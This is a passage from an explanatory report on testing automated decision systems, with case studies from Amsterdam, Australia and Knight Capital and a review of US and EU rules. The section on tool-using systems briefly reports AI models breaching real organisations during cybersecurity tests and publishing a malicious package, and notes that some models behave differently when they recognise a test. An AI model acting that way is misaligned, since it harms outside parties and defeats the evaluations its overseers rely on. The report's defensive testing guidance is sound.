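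Raff and colleagues' other evidence is limited. They rated the likelihood of each type of attack by their own judgement, then reviewed eight published cases, which can't show how often evasion succeeds because unnoticed attacks go unrecorded. They found that changes to the process could have reduced the risk in most of the eight. In one case, criminals in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a government tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints or, better, registration in person, but a benefits office that required everyone to register in person would also turn away honest applicants who can't travel.

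One of their recommendations, checking a random sample of decisions for signs of attack, would help an office estimate *p*. If the office's caseworkers examine 900 unflagged applications and find no deliberate alteration, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 0.33%, or 150 of the 45,000 unflagged applications a year. This works only if caseworkers can recognise an alteration.

Raff and colleagues make exceptions to their general conclusion for governments, banks and suppliers whose models many customers use, so it does not cover most systems that large numbers of people depend on. Their advice about process still applies to these systems. In the benefits example, verifying one field protected more cases than retraining did, so it would be wasteful to build a robust model before trying verification.

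Process measures are less effective when attackers can obtain the model itself. One of the eight cases concerned antivirus software from Cylance. Anyone could buy the product, study it at home and work out how to disguise a malicious file, and Raff and colleagues concluded that a more robust model was one of the few practical remedies. A supplier that installs the same decision model on computers at many offices faces a similar risk, because attackers with one leaked copy could test it as often as they liked without any office being able to log the attempts.

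The cost calculation also changes when offices share a model. If all 600 escapes happen at one office, they cost £720,000 a year, so a robust model that costs £1 million would cost more than it saved in the first year. If twenty identical offices use the model and the same change works at each, they lose £14.4 million a year in total, while the robust model would cost each office £50,000. No office would find the robust model worth paying for alone, so the supplier should run the attack tests for all its customers.

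## Trying the whole system before full release

Tests on stored files can show how a model behaves, but they leave out much of the decision system, such as the live records, the caseworkers and the means of switching everything off. To test these parts together, an institution brings the system closer to real decisions in stages. The system's mistakes can do more harm with each stage.

### From past cases to full use

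| Stage | What happens | What the office can learn | Who can come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The system processes past applications as they stood on arrival | Error rates, and differences from earlier decisions | Nobody directly, though staff reopen personal files |
| Shadow run | The system scores live applications and staff ignore the output | Whether live data and the weekly number of flags match expectations | Nobody, unless the output reaches the people who decide |
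| Pilot | Staff act on the output for a limited number of applicants | How staff and applicants respond, and whether the system beats the present procedure | Applicants in the pilot |
| Staged release | The office extends the system in steps | Rare faults and the effects of scale | A growing share of applicants |

The hypothetical benefits office expects its model to flag about 96 applications a week. Suppose the shadow run flags 140 because employment records reach the live system two days after the application, whereas the stored files used in the replay were complete. The office can correct the timing before anyone has to wait for a needless check.

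During a shadow run, the office can tell whether a flag is right only if someone checks the application. Caseworkers already spend their 100 weekly checks on applications they choose themselves, so the office needs extra checks for the flagged applications they didn't choose. If caseworkers correct the errors they find in these extra checks, the model's output has affected those applicants, and for them the shadow run has become a small pilot. The office should decide beforehand how to treat these cases, because it can hardly ignore an underpayment once it knows about it.

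US federal rules exempt some pilot programs, even though mistakes in a pilot program affect real people. Applicants cannot consent to a check they don't know about, so the office should at least tell them that a trial is under way and how to complain.

After a successful pilot, the office might extend the system to a tenth of applications. At that stage, it would normally flag about 8 sound applications a week. If a fault doubled that number, 8 more people a week would face a pointless check, compared with 77 at full scale. But rare faults are harder to spot at a small stage, where one that affects a single application in 5,000 would appear about once a year. Robodebt's managers expanded so abruptly after a limited release that they left themselves no time to learn from the results.

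The office also needs to rehearse returning to its old procedure on an ordinary working day. Caseworkers have to remember how to choose applications themselves, and someone has to decide what happens to flagged applications already in the queue. If the office has dismissed the experienced staff whom the model replaced, it may be unable to return to the old procedure.

### How large a pilot has to be

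A pilot gives the clearest comparison when it runs the model and the present procedure at the same time. Each week the office randomly divides its 960 or so applications into two halves. The model chooses about 50 applications to check from one half, and caseworkers choose 50 from the other. The staff who carry out the checks should not know whether the model or a caseworker chose an application.

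The number of checks needed in each arm is approximately

*n* = [1.96√(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))]² / (*p* − *q*)².

Here *p* is the model's precision, *q* is the alternative's precision, and *m* is their average. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of wrongly finding a difference if the two were equally precise. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the stated size if it exists.

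Caseworkers had a precision of 12% last year, but people often take more care when managers are comparing them with a machine. The office therefore assumes in its planning that their precision is now 15%.

| Alternative to a model with 20% precision | Checks in each arm | Weeks at 100 checks a week |
|---|---:|---:|
| Caseworkers at last year's 12% | 330 | 7 |
| Caseworkers at 15% | 900 | 18 |
| The simple rule, at 16% | 1,450 | 29 |

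With only 200 checks in each arm, the pilot would detect the difference between 15% and 20% about a quarter of the time. If a manager then reported "no significant difference", that result would reflect the pilot's small size more than the model's quality.

With 900 checks in each arm, a model that works as expected would send 720 sound applications to a check and the caseworkers would send 765, so the pilot would add no burden. If the model's precision were only 5%, it would send 855, which is 90 more than the caseworkers. The office should fix the pilot's length in advance and not stop early because the model happens to be ahead, but it can always stop to prevent harm.

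To measure recall as well, the office needs the usual random sample of unflagged applications in both arms.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Until then, caseworkers had screened every application and referred suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people, be right more often and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

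The model used 15 inputs covering applicants' addresses and housing, earlier benefits, income and assets. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes such as postal codes. They chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to the inputs. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further scrutiny, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by an investigative newsroom.

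The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. City officials admitted that the labels depended partly on subjective judgement.

For its replay, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same comparison on its caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

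These comparisons use the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. The city chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports published figures for the first version of the model that show how much the choice matters:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
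| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |

About half the cases behind these figures warranted investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. The comparison between groups is therefore more informative than the rates. Among people who had done nothing to warrant an investigation, the gap between groups was much wider than on the city's measure. But a flag was more often right for a non-Dutch applicant than for a Dutch one.

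To correct the bias, the city changed how much each training case counted. Applicants with a non-Western nationality counted for less if they had warranted investigation and for more if they had not. The city did the opposite for applicants with a Western nationality. This weakens patterns the model might otherwise learn, such as treating several past addresses as suspicious because many migrants in the old investigations had moved often.

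After this reweighting, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not correct for other characteristics. Lighthouse Reports found that the first version had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that their disadvantage grew after the reweighting.

In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, gives April to July. According to the entry, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone from another department made the final decision.

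The model led to more investigations, and its flags were about as likely to be right as the caseworkers' had been. The bias also changed direction, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, which is plausible for a model trained on data with so many true cases. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags, but a low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed.

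Chance may partly explain the gap, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing groups. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. A 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

The published accounts disagree about whether the city could compare the model with its caseworkers during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old selection process, which left nothing to compare it with. Both accounts could be true if staff checked the model's choices but nobody made an independent selection. Randomly assigning applications to either the model or caseworkers would have allowed the comparison.

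Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model, but its manager acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say it was not discriminating. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have struggled to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

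The city's register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use. The entry still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications, although the pilot contradicted this.

### Two readings of the Amsterdam pilot

Smart Check was arguably a success for testing. The replay exposed one bias, the pilot exposed another, and the city stopped after 1,600 applications. Robodebt's officials, by contrast, went ahead despite unfavourable results before launch. Smart Check's tests also uncovered a bias in the caseworkers' decisions that nobody had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that by stopping, the city chose to return to that biased process. The city promised a report on it but has postponed the date several times.

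Critics thought the city should never have used the system on real applicants. The Participation Council, a committee of benefits recipients and their advocates, asked the city to drop it in March 2022. The council argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its objections had already led the city to use fewer inputs and exclude age. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that correcting for nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women. He also questioned whether a government may use past data to judge behaviour that it can't predict.

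De Zwart's warning about smaller groups is a reason to test those groups if there are enough cases. He was right to worry, as parents did end up worse off. His objection to prediction is weaker here, as it is for the benefits office, because any errors already existed.

The critics have a good case that this version was not ready. Neither account of the project describes a shadow run between the replay and the pilot. The city could have scored applications in early 2023 and had experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, as they did for the replay, without affecting the applicants. That would very probably have revealed the excess of flags, and perhaps the reversed bias, before the model sent anyone to an investigator. Better error rates would not have settled the political question of whether a city should score every applicant to find a small number of fraudulent claims.

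### Whether staff notice errors and can overrule them

Amsterdam wrote instructions and trained its staff to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny. A tester still has to measure whether the training works.

The benefits office could mix 100 old applications that it knows to be sound into caseworkers' ordinary work. Half the caseworkers would see a given file with a flag, and the other half would see it without one. If they report serious errors in 10 of the files when flagged but only 4 when unflagged, the flag accounts for 6 false findings per 100 files. The office should repeat the test with applications that contain errors the model missed. If caseworkers find 70 of 100 when they see no score but only 55 when the screen shows "low risk", the display is causing them to miss errors. The test files need a hidden mark so that they never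 trigger a payment or a letter.

Noticing an error is useless if the caseworker can't act on it. The tester should ask caseworkers to overrule a set of wrong outputs and then follow each one through to the payment, recording how long it took, whether a manager had to approve it, and whether the software restored the original result overnight without notice.

The rate at which staff overrule the output is hard to interpret on its own. A rate of 1% could mean that the model is rarely wrong, or that caseworkers are too busy or too nervous to disagree with it. The office also needs to know whether overruling improves decisions. To find out, it can ask experienced colleagues to judge a sample of the disputed files without seeing either the model's result or the caseworker's.

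### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

In November 2025, Australia's health department largely removed humans' power to overrule a system that decides how much care older people receive at home. Assessors must use the Integrated Assessment Tool for everyone who applies to the Support at Home programme. They interview the applicant and enter the answers. An algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, and a second algorithm sets the applicant's priority. The department insists that the system is a set of rules, not artificial intelligence, according to HelloCare (2025).

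The levels run from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year, and a result one level too low can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

The department held a trial well before the launch. In the three months from April 2023, assessors completed 22,002 assessments, according to documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law. But the trial was mainly meant to collect data for building the classification system, so it could not show how well the finished system worked. It also collected little data from some parts of the assessment. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the questionnaires on incontinence and depression, probably because most did not meet the criteria for them. Assessors rarely used the tests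 of memory and thinking until the department reminded them.

Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the trial data, advised that running such a system for a time without any direct effect on funding is prudent. That would have been a shadow run, or close to one. The review took into account that a person might still make the final funding decision. Its scope did not include whether the system would be good enough to use without that person.

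The department later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024 to 2025 to revise the algorithm, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Those assessments shaped the final version, so they can't independently test it. In testimony quoted in The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, an official said it was "quite difficult to say" whether the final algorithm was 97% the same as the one tested. The official argued that validating each step can replace a single evaluation at the end. Validating each step is useful, but it can miss faults that appear only when the steps run together.

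The rules on overriding changed late. Officials told a Senate inquiry that the decision to remove the override was made in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Yet HelloCare reports that a guide for assessors from May 2025 still allowed them to accept or adjust results. On 31 October 2025, the day before launch, the department issued a manual that limited overrides to short-term care and residential care. In it, the department told assessors not to use the function to move someone between levels, such as from level 3 to level 4.

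The department argues that barring overrides keeps decisions consistent. Funding is limited, and if some assessors are more generous than others, two people with the same needs will receive different amounts. A test could show whether this benefit outweighs the errors assessors would have corrected. Suppose assessors disagree with the algorithm in 300 cases, and a panel of clinicians chooses a level for each person without seeing either result. If the panel's choice matches the assessors' in 200 cases and the algorithm's in 100, allowing overrides would correct more errors than it introduced. If the numbers were reversed, the department would have good evidence for its rule.

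Experts used people's assessment answers to estimate how much support they would need, but according to the Hindustan Times article, no public study has compared the results with the care people turned out to need. About 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment by then. That number doesn't measure the error rate, because many people with a wrong result won't know it is wrong or have the energy to appeal.

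In 2026, the department set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. In June, an opposition senator championed a bill to restore the override (HelloCare, 2026). The department also introduced a way to edit completed assessments, but an expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* criticised the change for avoiding deeper questions about the tool. If assessors can change answers but not results, some may adjust the answers until the result looks right, which would corrupt the data for any later review.

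Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that the department published some of its calculation rules on 6 October 2026 and that the government announced a new route for reviewing decisions ten days later. On 26 October, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He recommended a law letting officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. According to EconoTimes, the department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The Ombudsman also found that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct.

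In November a Senate committee also recommended changing the law to allow overrides, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. This was one of 19 recommendations in an interim report. The government has announced plans to let people intervene when a result is "clearly incorrect", according to the industry body Ageing Australia. It expects the new review route to open in January 2027 and an independent review of the algorithms to report in the first half of that year. Whoever runs the new route will need to define "clearly incorrect" precisely enough for two officials to reach the same answer, or the route will bring back the inconsistency the department wanted to remove.

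### Installation and load

A system can pass every trial and still fail because staff install it incorrectly. In late July 2012, the American broker Knight Capital installed new order-routing software on its servers. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician failed to copy the new program to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The new program reused a setting that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

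When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers worked properly. The eighth ran the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent millions of orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and lost more than $460 million. Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the old function, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new program from the seven working servers, which activated the old function on those servers too.

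Testing the new program in a laboratory would not have exposed this fault, because the program was sound. Knight needed to compare the versions installed on its servers, send the same trial orders through each server and rehearse removing the new program. The benefits office can run a similar test by sending 50 stored applications with known scores to each of its servers before opening.

The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (RTS 6), require firms to test trading algorithms before using or substantially updating them, and to keep the test environment separate from live trading. Firms must begin live use within preset limits, for example on the number and value of orders, and must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately.

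Article 10 requires a firm to stress test its systems at twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and at twice its highest trading volume in that period. These tests are part of a yearly self-assessment, so a firm does not have to repeat them before every release. They show whether a system can cope with a busy market. They would probably not have prevented Knight's losses, because the faulty server generated the excess orders itself. Limits on orders and a quick way to cancel them offer better protection against that kind of failure.

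Suppose the benefits office received 1,400 applications in its busiest week of the past six months. A test on the same principle would use 2,800. The servers might handle them easily, but the model would flag 280 of them at its usual rate. That is nearly three times what caseworkers can check in a week, and more than the 200 flags that trigger the office's stop rule. A load test therefore has to include the people who receive the output.

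### Systems that act through software tools

Some language models can send emails, change records or run programs, so a mistake during a test can harm people outside it unless the tester has isolated the system. Anadolu Agency (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that models from the AI company Anthropic broke into three real organisations during evaluations dating back to April, which the company had set up incorrectly. One model published a malicious package in a public software library, and the package ran on 15 systems.

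When the benefits office tests a system that can take actions, the test environment should block access to outside systems, because telling the model to stay inside the test is not enough. Before the test begins, a technician should try to reach the internet, the real email server and the live database from inside the environment. Every attempt should fail and set off an alert. The environment should contain only invented applicants and passwords that work nowhere else, so that a leak exposes nothing of value.

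A shadow run is also harder to arrange for such a system. The office could have it record its proposed actions without carrying them out, but its second action often depends on the result of the first. If it proposes to ask an employer about an applicant's wages, the test ends there unless something replies. The tester therefore has to simulate employers and records that respond realistically, including with errors and delays.

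The tester should record the system's actions as well as its final answers, because a system might reach the right decision about an applicant after opening ten other people's files. Even if it completed 1,000 independent test tasks without opening an unrelated record, by the rule of three the result would still be consistent with as many as 150 such incidents a year among 50,000 applications. The office can reduce that risk by giving the system access to only one applicant's records at a time and requiring a caseworker to approve any action it can't undo. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so for those models good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence than the number of completed tasks suggests.

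## Legal duties to test and independent checks of the evidence

By the end of its trials, the benefits office has a file of test results, and someone must judge whether they justify releasing the system. In some sectors, official rules specify who must examine such a file and what it must contain. American federal agencies, large American banks and suppliers of AI in the European Union each work under different rules.

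### American federal agencies

Federal agencies follow the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). Its testing duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies must presume that some uses are high-impact, including deciding benefits claims and detecting fraud against public services, unless an official explains in writing why a particular use is not. This presumption would probably cover the hypothetical benefits office's model if the office were a federal agency.

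Before using such a system, the agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. It must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefits with the existing process. Someone in the agency who took no part in development then reviews the assessment for gaps. The agency passes any comments to the person who accepts the risk and signs.

The signature makes one person answerable, but the memorandum gives the reviewer no power to stop a release. A reviewer could point out that nobody tested the model on self-employed applicants, and the manager could read the comment and sign anyway. Langevin (2026) notes in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the previous memorandum assigned the independent evaluation to the agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board. Now the reviewer may be a junior analyst criticising a project that their own director wants.

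Two exceptions weaken the duty further. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt in or out of the pilot where possible, and the agency should still apply the usual practices where practicable, but the exemption sets no maximum number of people or months. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must renew each waiver every year, report it to the budget office within 30 days and publish a summary.

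### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using their high-impact systems. A news outlet that covers federal technology then asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its findings, in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, include these:

| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Withdrew systems | Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. Labor reported that it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. |
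| Changed the label | The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records system was not high-impact. Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot tools. |
| Left requirements unmet | The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not meet every requirement. State listed no appeal process for either of its two. |
| Gave no public update or reply | Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security |

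The deadline clearly had some effect, since Veterans Affairs took systems out of use. Relabelling is harder to judge. A general office assistant such as Copilot may well play no important part in decisions about people, but relabelling it removes the duty to test without changing the system.

NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and that staff were still developing the monitoring. Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, but a completed field does not show that the underlying test was adequate. The Department of Energy had one of the few waivers in use, which waived independent review for a system it had classified as not high-impact, even though the requirement did not apply to such systems.

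The government's combined inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 uses of AI. Agencies classed about 430 of these (12%) as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies decided that another 110 were not high-impact, although the memorandum presumes that they are. Many agencies justified this by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

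Audits have not filled the gap. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the budget office's AI guidance, as of January 2026, did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges chosen by experts. The audit did not assess the quality of agencies' tests. Poor compliance also predates the current memorandum. Langevin cites a 2023 study in which fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal AI policies could be verified.

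### Large American banks

On 17 April 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on models that banks had followed since 2011. They expect the new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Under SR 26-2, the amount of testing depends on a model's materiality, which combines its purpose with how much of the bank's business depends on its output. A bank may do little more than list a model it considers immaterial and watch its performance. A more important model needs rigorous validation, in which validators assess whether its design and assumptions make sense, compare its output with real outcomes and monitor it in use. Banks generally complete validation before first use. If an urgent business need prevents this, the bank should explain the model's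 limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who have the knowledge, independence and standing to get changes made. The federal agencies' reviewers may lack that standing. An institution can check its own records to see whether reviewers' concerns have led to changes. If a reviewer has raised 40 serious concerns in three years and no release has changed as a result, the reviewer probably has no influence.

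Banks should assess their models together as well as individually. Suppose a bank's mortgage, credit card and car loan models all use one supplier's estimate of income. Each model may pass its own validation, but an error in the estimate would affect all three at once. Listing every model's inputs side by side would reveal this dependence within one bank. But if ten banks use the same supplier, each will record its own dependence, and SR 26-2 does not make anyone responsible for combining these records.

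The main weakness of SR 26-2 is that a bank can ignore it. The regulators state that it contains no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice, but by then the harm may have happened. The guidance also defines model risk in terms of financial consequences. A bank could therefore treat a model that wrongly refuses a thousand small borrowers as immaterial, unless a law, such as the ban on discrimination in lending, makes the bank look more closely.

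### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring, credit assessment and access to essential public services. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test these systems against predefined metrics and thresholds before they go on the market or into service.

*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists the evidence a company could show under that article, such as documented error rates, reports of tests under difficult conditions and security test results. It separates these yes-or-no items from questions that need judgement, such as whether the robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

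These duties do not yet apply because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or benefits, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists a final deadline of August 2030 for certain high-risk systems used by public authorities, so some benefits offices may have almost four years left to comply.

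The delay is partly because the technical standards are late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised, can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

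The standards that matter most to a tester are at different stages:

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Draft sent to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026, as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) |
| Cybersecurity | Draft at the same stage since May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* |
| Accuracy | Separate project begun on 4 August 2026 |
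| Robustness | Separate project begun on 4 August 2026 |

The dates for accuracy and robustness come from the project pages for *AI trustworthiness framework* at DIN, the German standards body. That leaves 16 months before the duties for stand-alone systems begin. Companies can comply without a standard, but they will have to decide for themselves how much robustness testing is enough and be ready to defend that decision.

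The evidence usually won't go to an outsider. Apart from some biometric systems, companies that supply stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

### Systems that escape the rules

| | M-25-21 | SR 26-2 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before first use | Required, except in pilots and under waivers | Generally expected, except in urgent cases | Required from December 2027 or August 2028 |
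| Who checks the evidence | An uninvolved person in the agency | Objective experts with standing | Usually the supplier itself |
| Result of non-compliance | The agency must stop using the system | No supervisory criticism for that alone | Possible fines, suspension or recall |
| Left out | Purely rule-based systems and national security systems | Deterministic rules, generative AI and agentic AI | Rules written entirely by people, and military and national security uses |

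A scheme like Robodebt would fall outside both American definitions. M-25-21 does not cover systems that only follow rules people wrote, and SR 26-2 excludes simple arithmetic and deterministic rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The AI Act would probably not cover it either. Fixed rules are easier to test, so it is reasonable to require less work for them, but after Robodebt it is hard to justify requiring none. Canada's directive avoids this gap because it can cover fixed rules.

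SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can act through software tools, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank replaced a regression that scores loan applications with a language model, the guidance would no longer apply, although the new system would be harder to test. The bank is supposed to rely on its own controls instead. According to the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC and the other two regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems. M-25-21, by contrast, expressly covers generative AI.

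An institution can also avoid a duty by arguing that a person makes the decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasoned that when an official independently reviews the supporting data, examines the logic and adopts the result, that review is the justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that summaries and recommendations about a candidate will logically greatly affect the outcome.

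He is right, and the office's own reasoning supports him in many cases. Suppose AI ranks 1,000 applicants and an official carefully reads the top 50 applications. Those 50 people have had an independent review, but the ranking was the only basis for rejecting the other 950. Likewise, no caseworker reviews the applications that the benefits office's model does not flag.

Independent review also takes time that agencies may not have. In October 2026, an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture said cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). An agency that skips testing because staff will review every result should have to show that those staff have time to do so.

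The European Commission takes the opposite view in draft guidelines. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement does not change whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. The Commission would also treat connected systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, so a company couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts.

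### Testing a model the supplier keeps closed

Many institutions buy a model without seeing its code or training data. M-25-21 still requires agencies to test such models. An agency can query the service and observe its output, or give the vendor test data and get the results. Under SR 26-2, a bank should also have vendor models validated, by its own staff or by outsiders, even if the vendor withholds the code.

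Of the two methods in M-25-21, querying the service directly is more reliable than giving the vendor test data. The benefits office can send the service 2,000 past applications, compare the flags with outcomes known only to the office, and calculate the error rates. It can then send altered copies, for example with employment records missing. If the office instead gives the vendor the applications with their outcomes, the vendor could adjust the model to fit them, and the office would have no way to tell. The office should keep the outcomes to itself and use fresh applications for the next test. M-25-21 advises agencies to make sure that vendors do not train directly on test data.

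If a service returns only "flag" or "pass", the office can't check calibration or try another threshold. The office also can't retrain the model to see how much the results depend on the random seed or on poisoned records.

The vendor may also update the model without notice. To detect this, the office can send the same 500 applications every week. If the service normally gives the same answer to the same input, and 12 results change, the old test results no longer describe the system in use.

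The office has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract, so it should ask then for the right to test, access to scores, notice of every update, and a list of failures that the vendor or other customers have found. Officials GAO interviewed at five agencies named contract terms and early testing among the difficulties of buying AI. GAO also found that some agencies buy AI as a continuing service in which the vendor supplies the output. Notice of updates is especially important under that arrangement.

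### How a reviewer reads a test file

A reviewer rarely has time to repeat every test, and a quick check of whether the reported numbers fit together often finds the worst problems. By definition,

share of cases flagged = recall × base rate / precision.

Suppose a vendor claims a recall of 50% and a precision of 40% when its model flags 10% of applications. At the benefits office, the model would flag 5,000 applications, 2,000 of them correctly. The office receives only 2,000 applications with serious errors, so recall would be 100% rather than the claimed 50%. The vendor's figures are consistent only if 8% of its test applications contained serious errors, twice the office's rate. If the model kept the same recall and false positive rate at the office, its precision there would be about 24%.

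The reviewer should next reproduce one key result from the original records. At the benefits office that would be recall, because it is only slightly above the minimum. The reviewer asks for the list of 200 serious errors in the test set, runs the exact version proposed for release and compares its flags with the original ones one by one. If the model again catches 100 errors but ten of them are in different applications, someone may have tested another version or prepared the data differently, even though recall is the same.

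The reviewer can also ask experienced caseworkers to judge the 200 cases again. If they decide that 40 were not serious after all, recall among the other 160 could range from 38% to 63%, depending on how many of the 40 the model had flagged.

To find untested conditions, the reviewer draws a grid with the listed conditions down one side and the acceptance criteria across the top, then marks each cell that has a result in the file. Suppose the file gives recall for all four of the benefits office's conditions but false positive rates by group for only one. The three empty cells all concern harm to honest applicants, so the reviewer should ask whether anyone ran those tests and left out the results. The grid covers only the listed conditions, so the reviewer should also ask caseworkers and welfare advisers what other conditions they would have tested.

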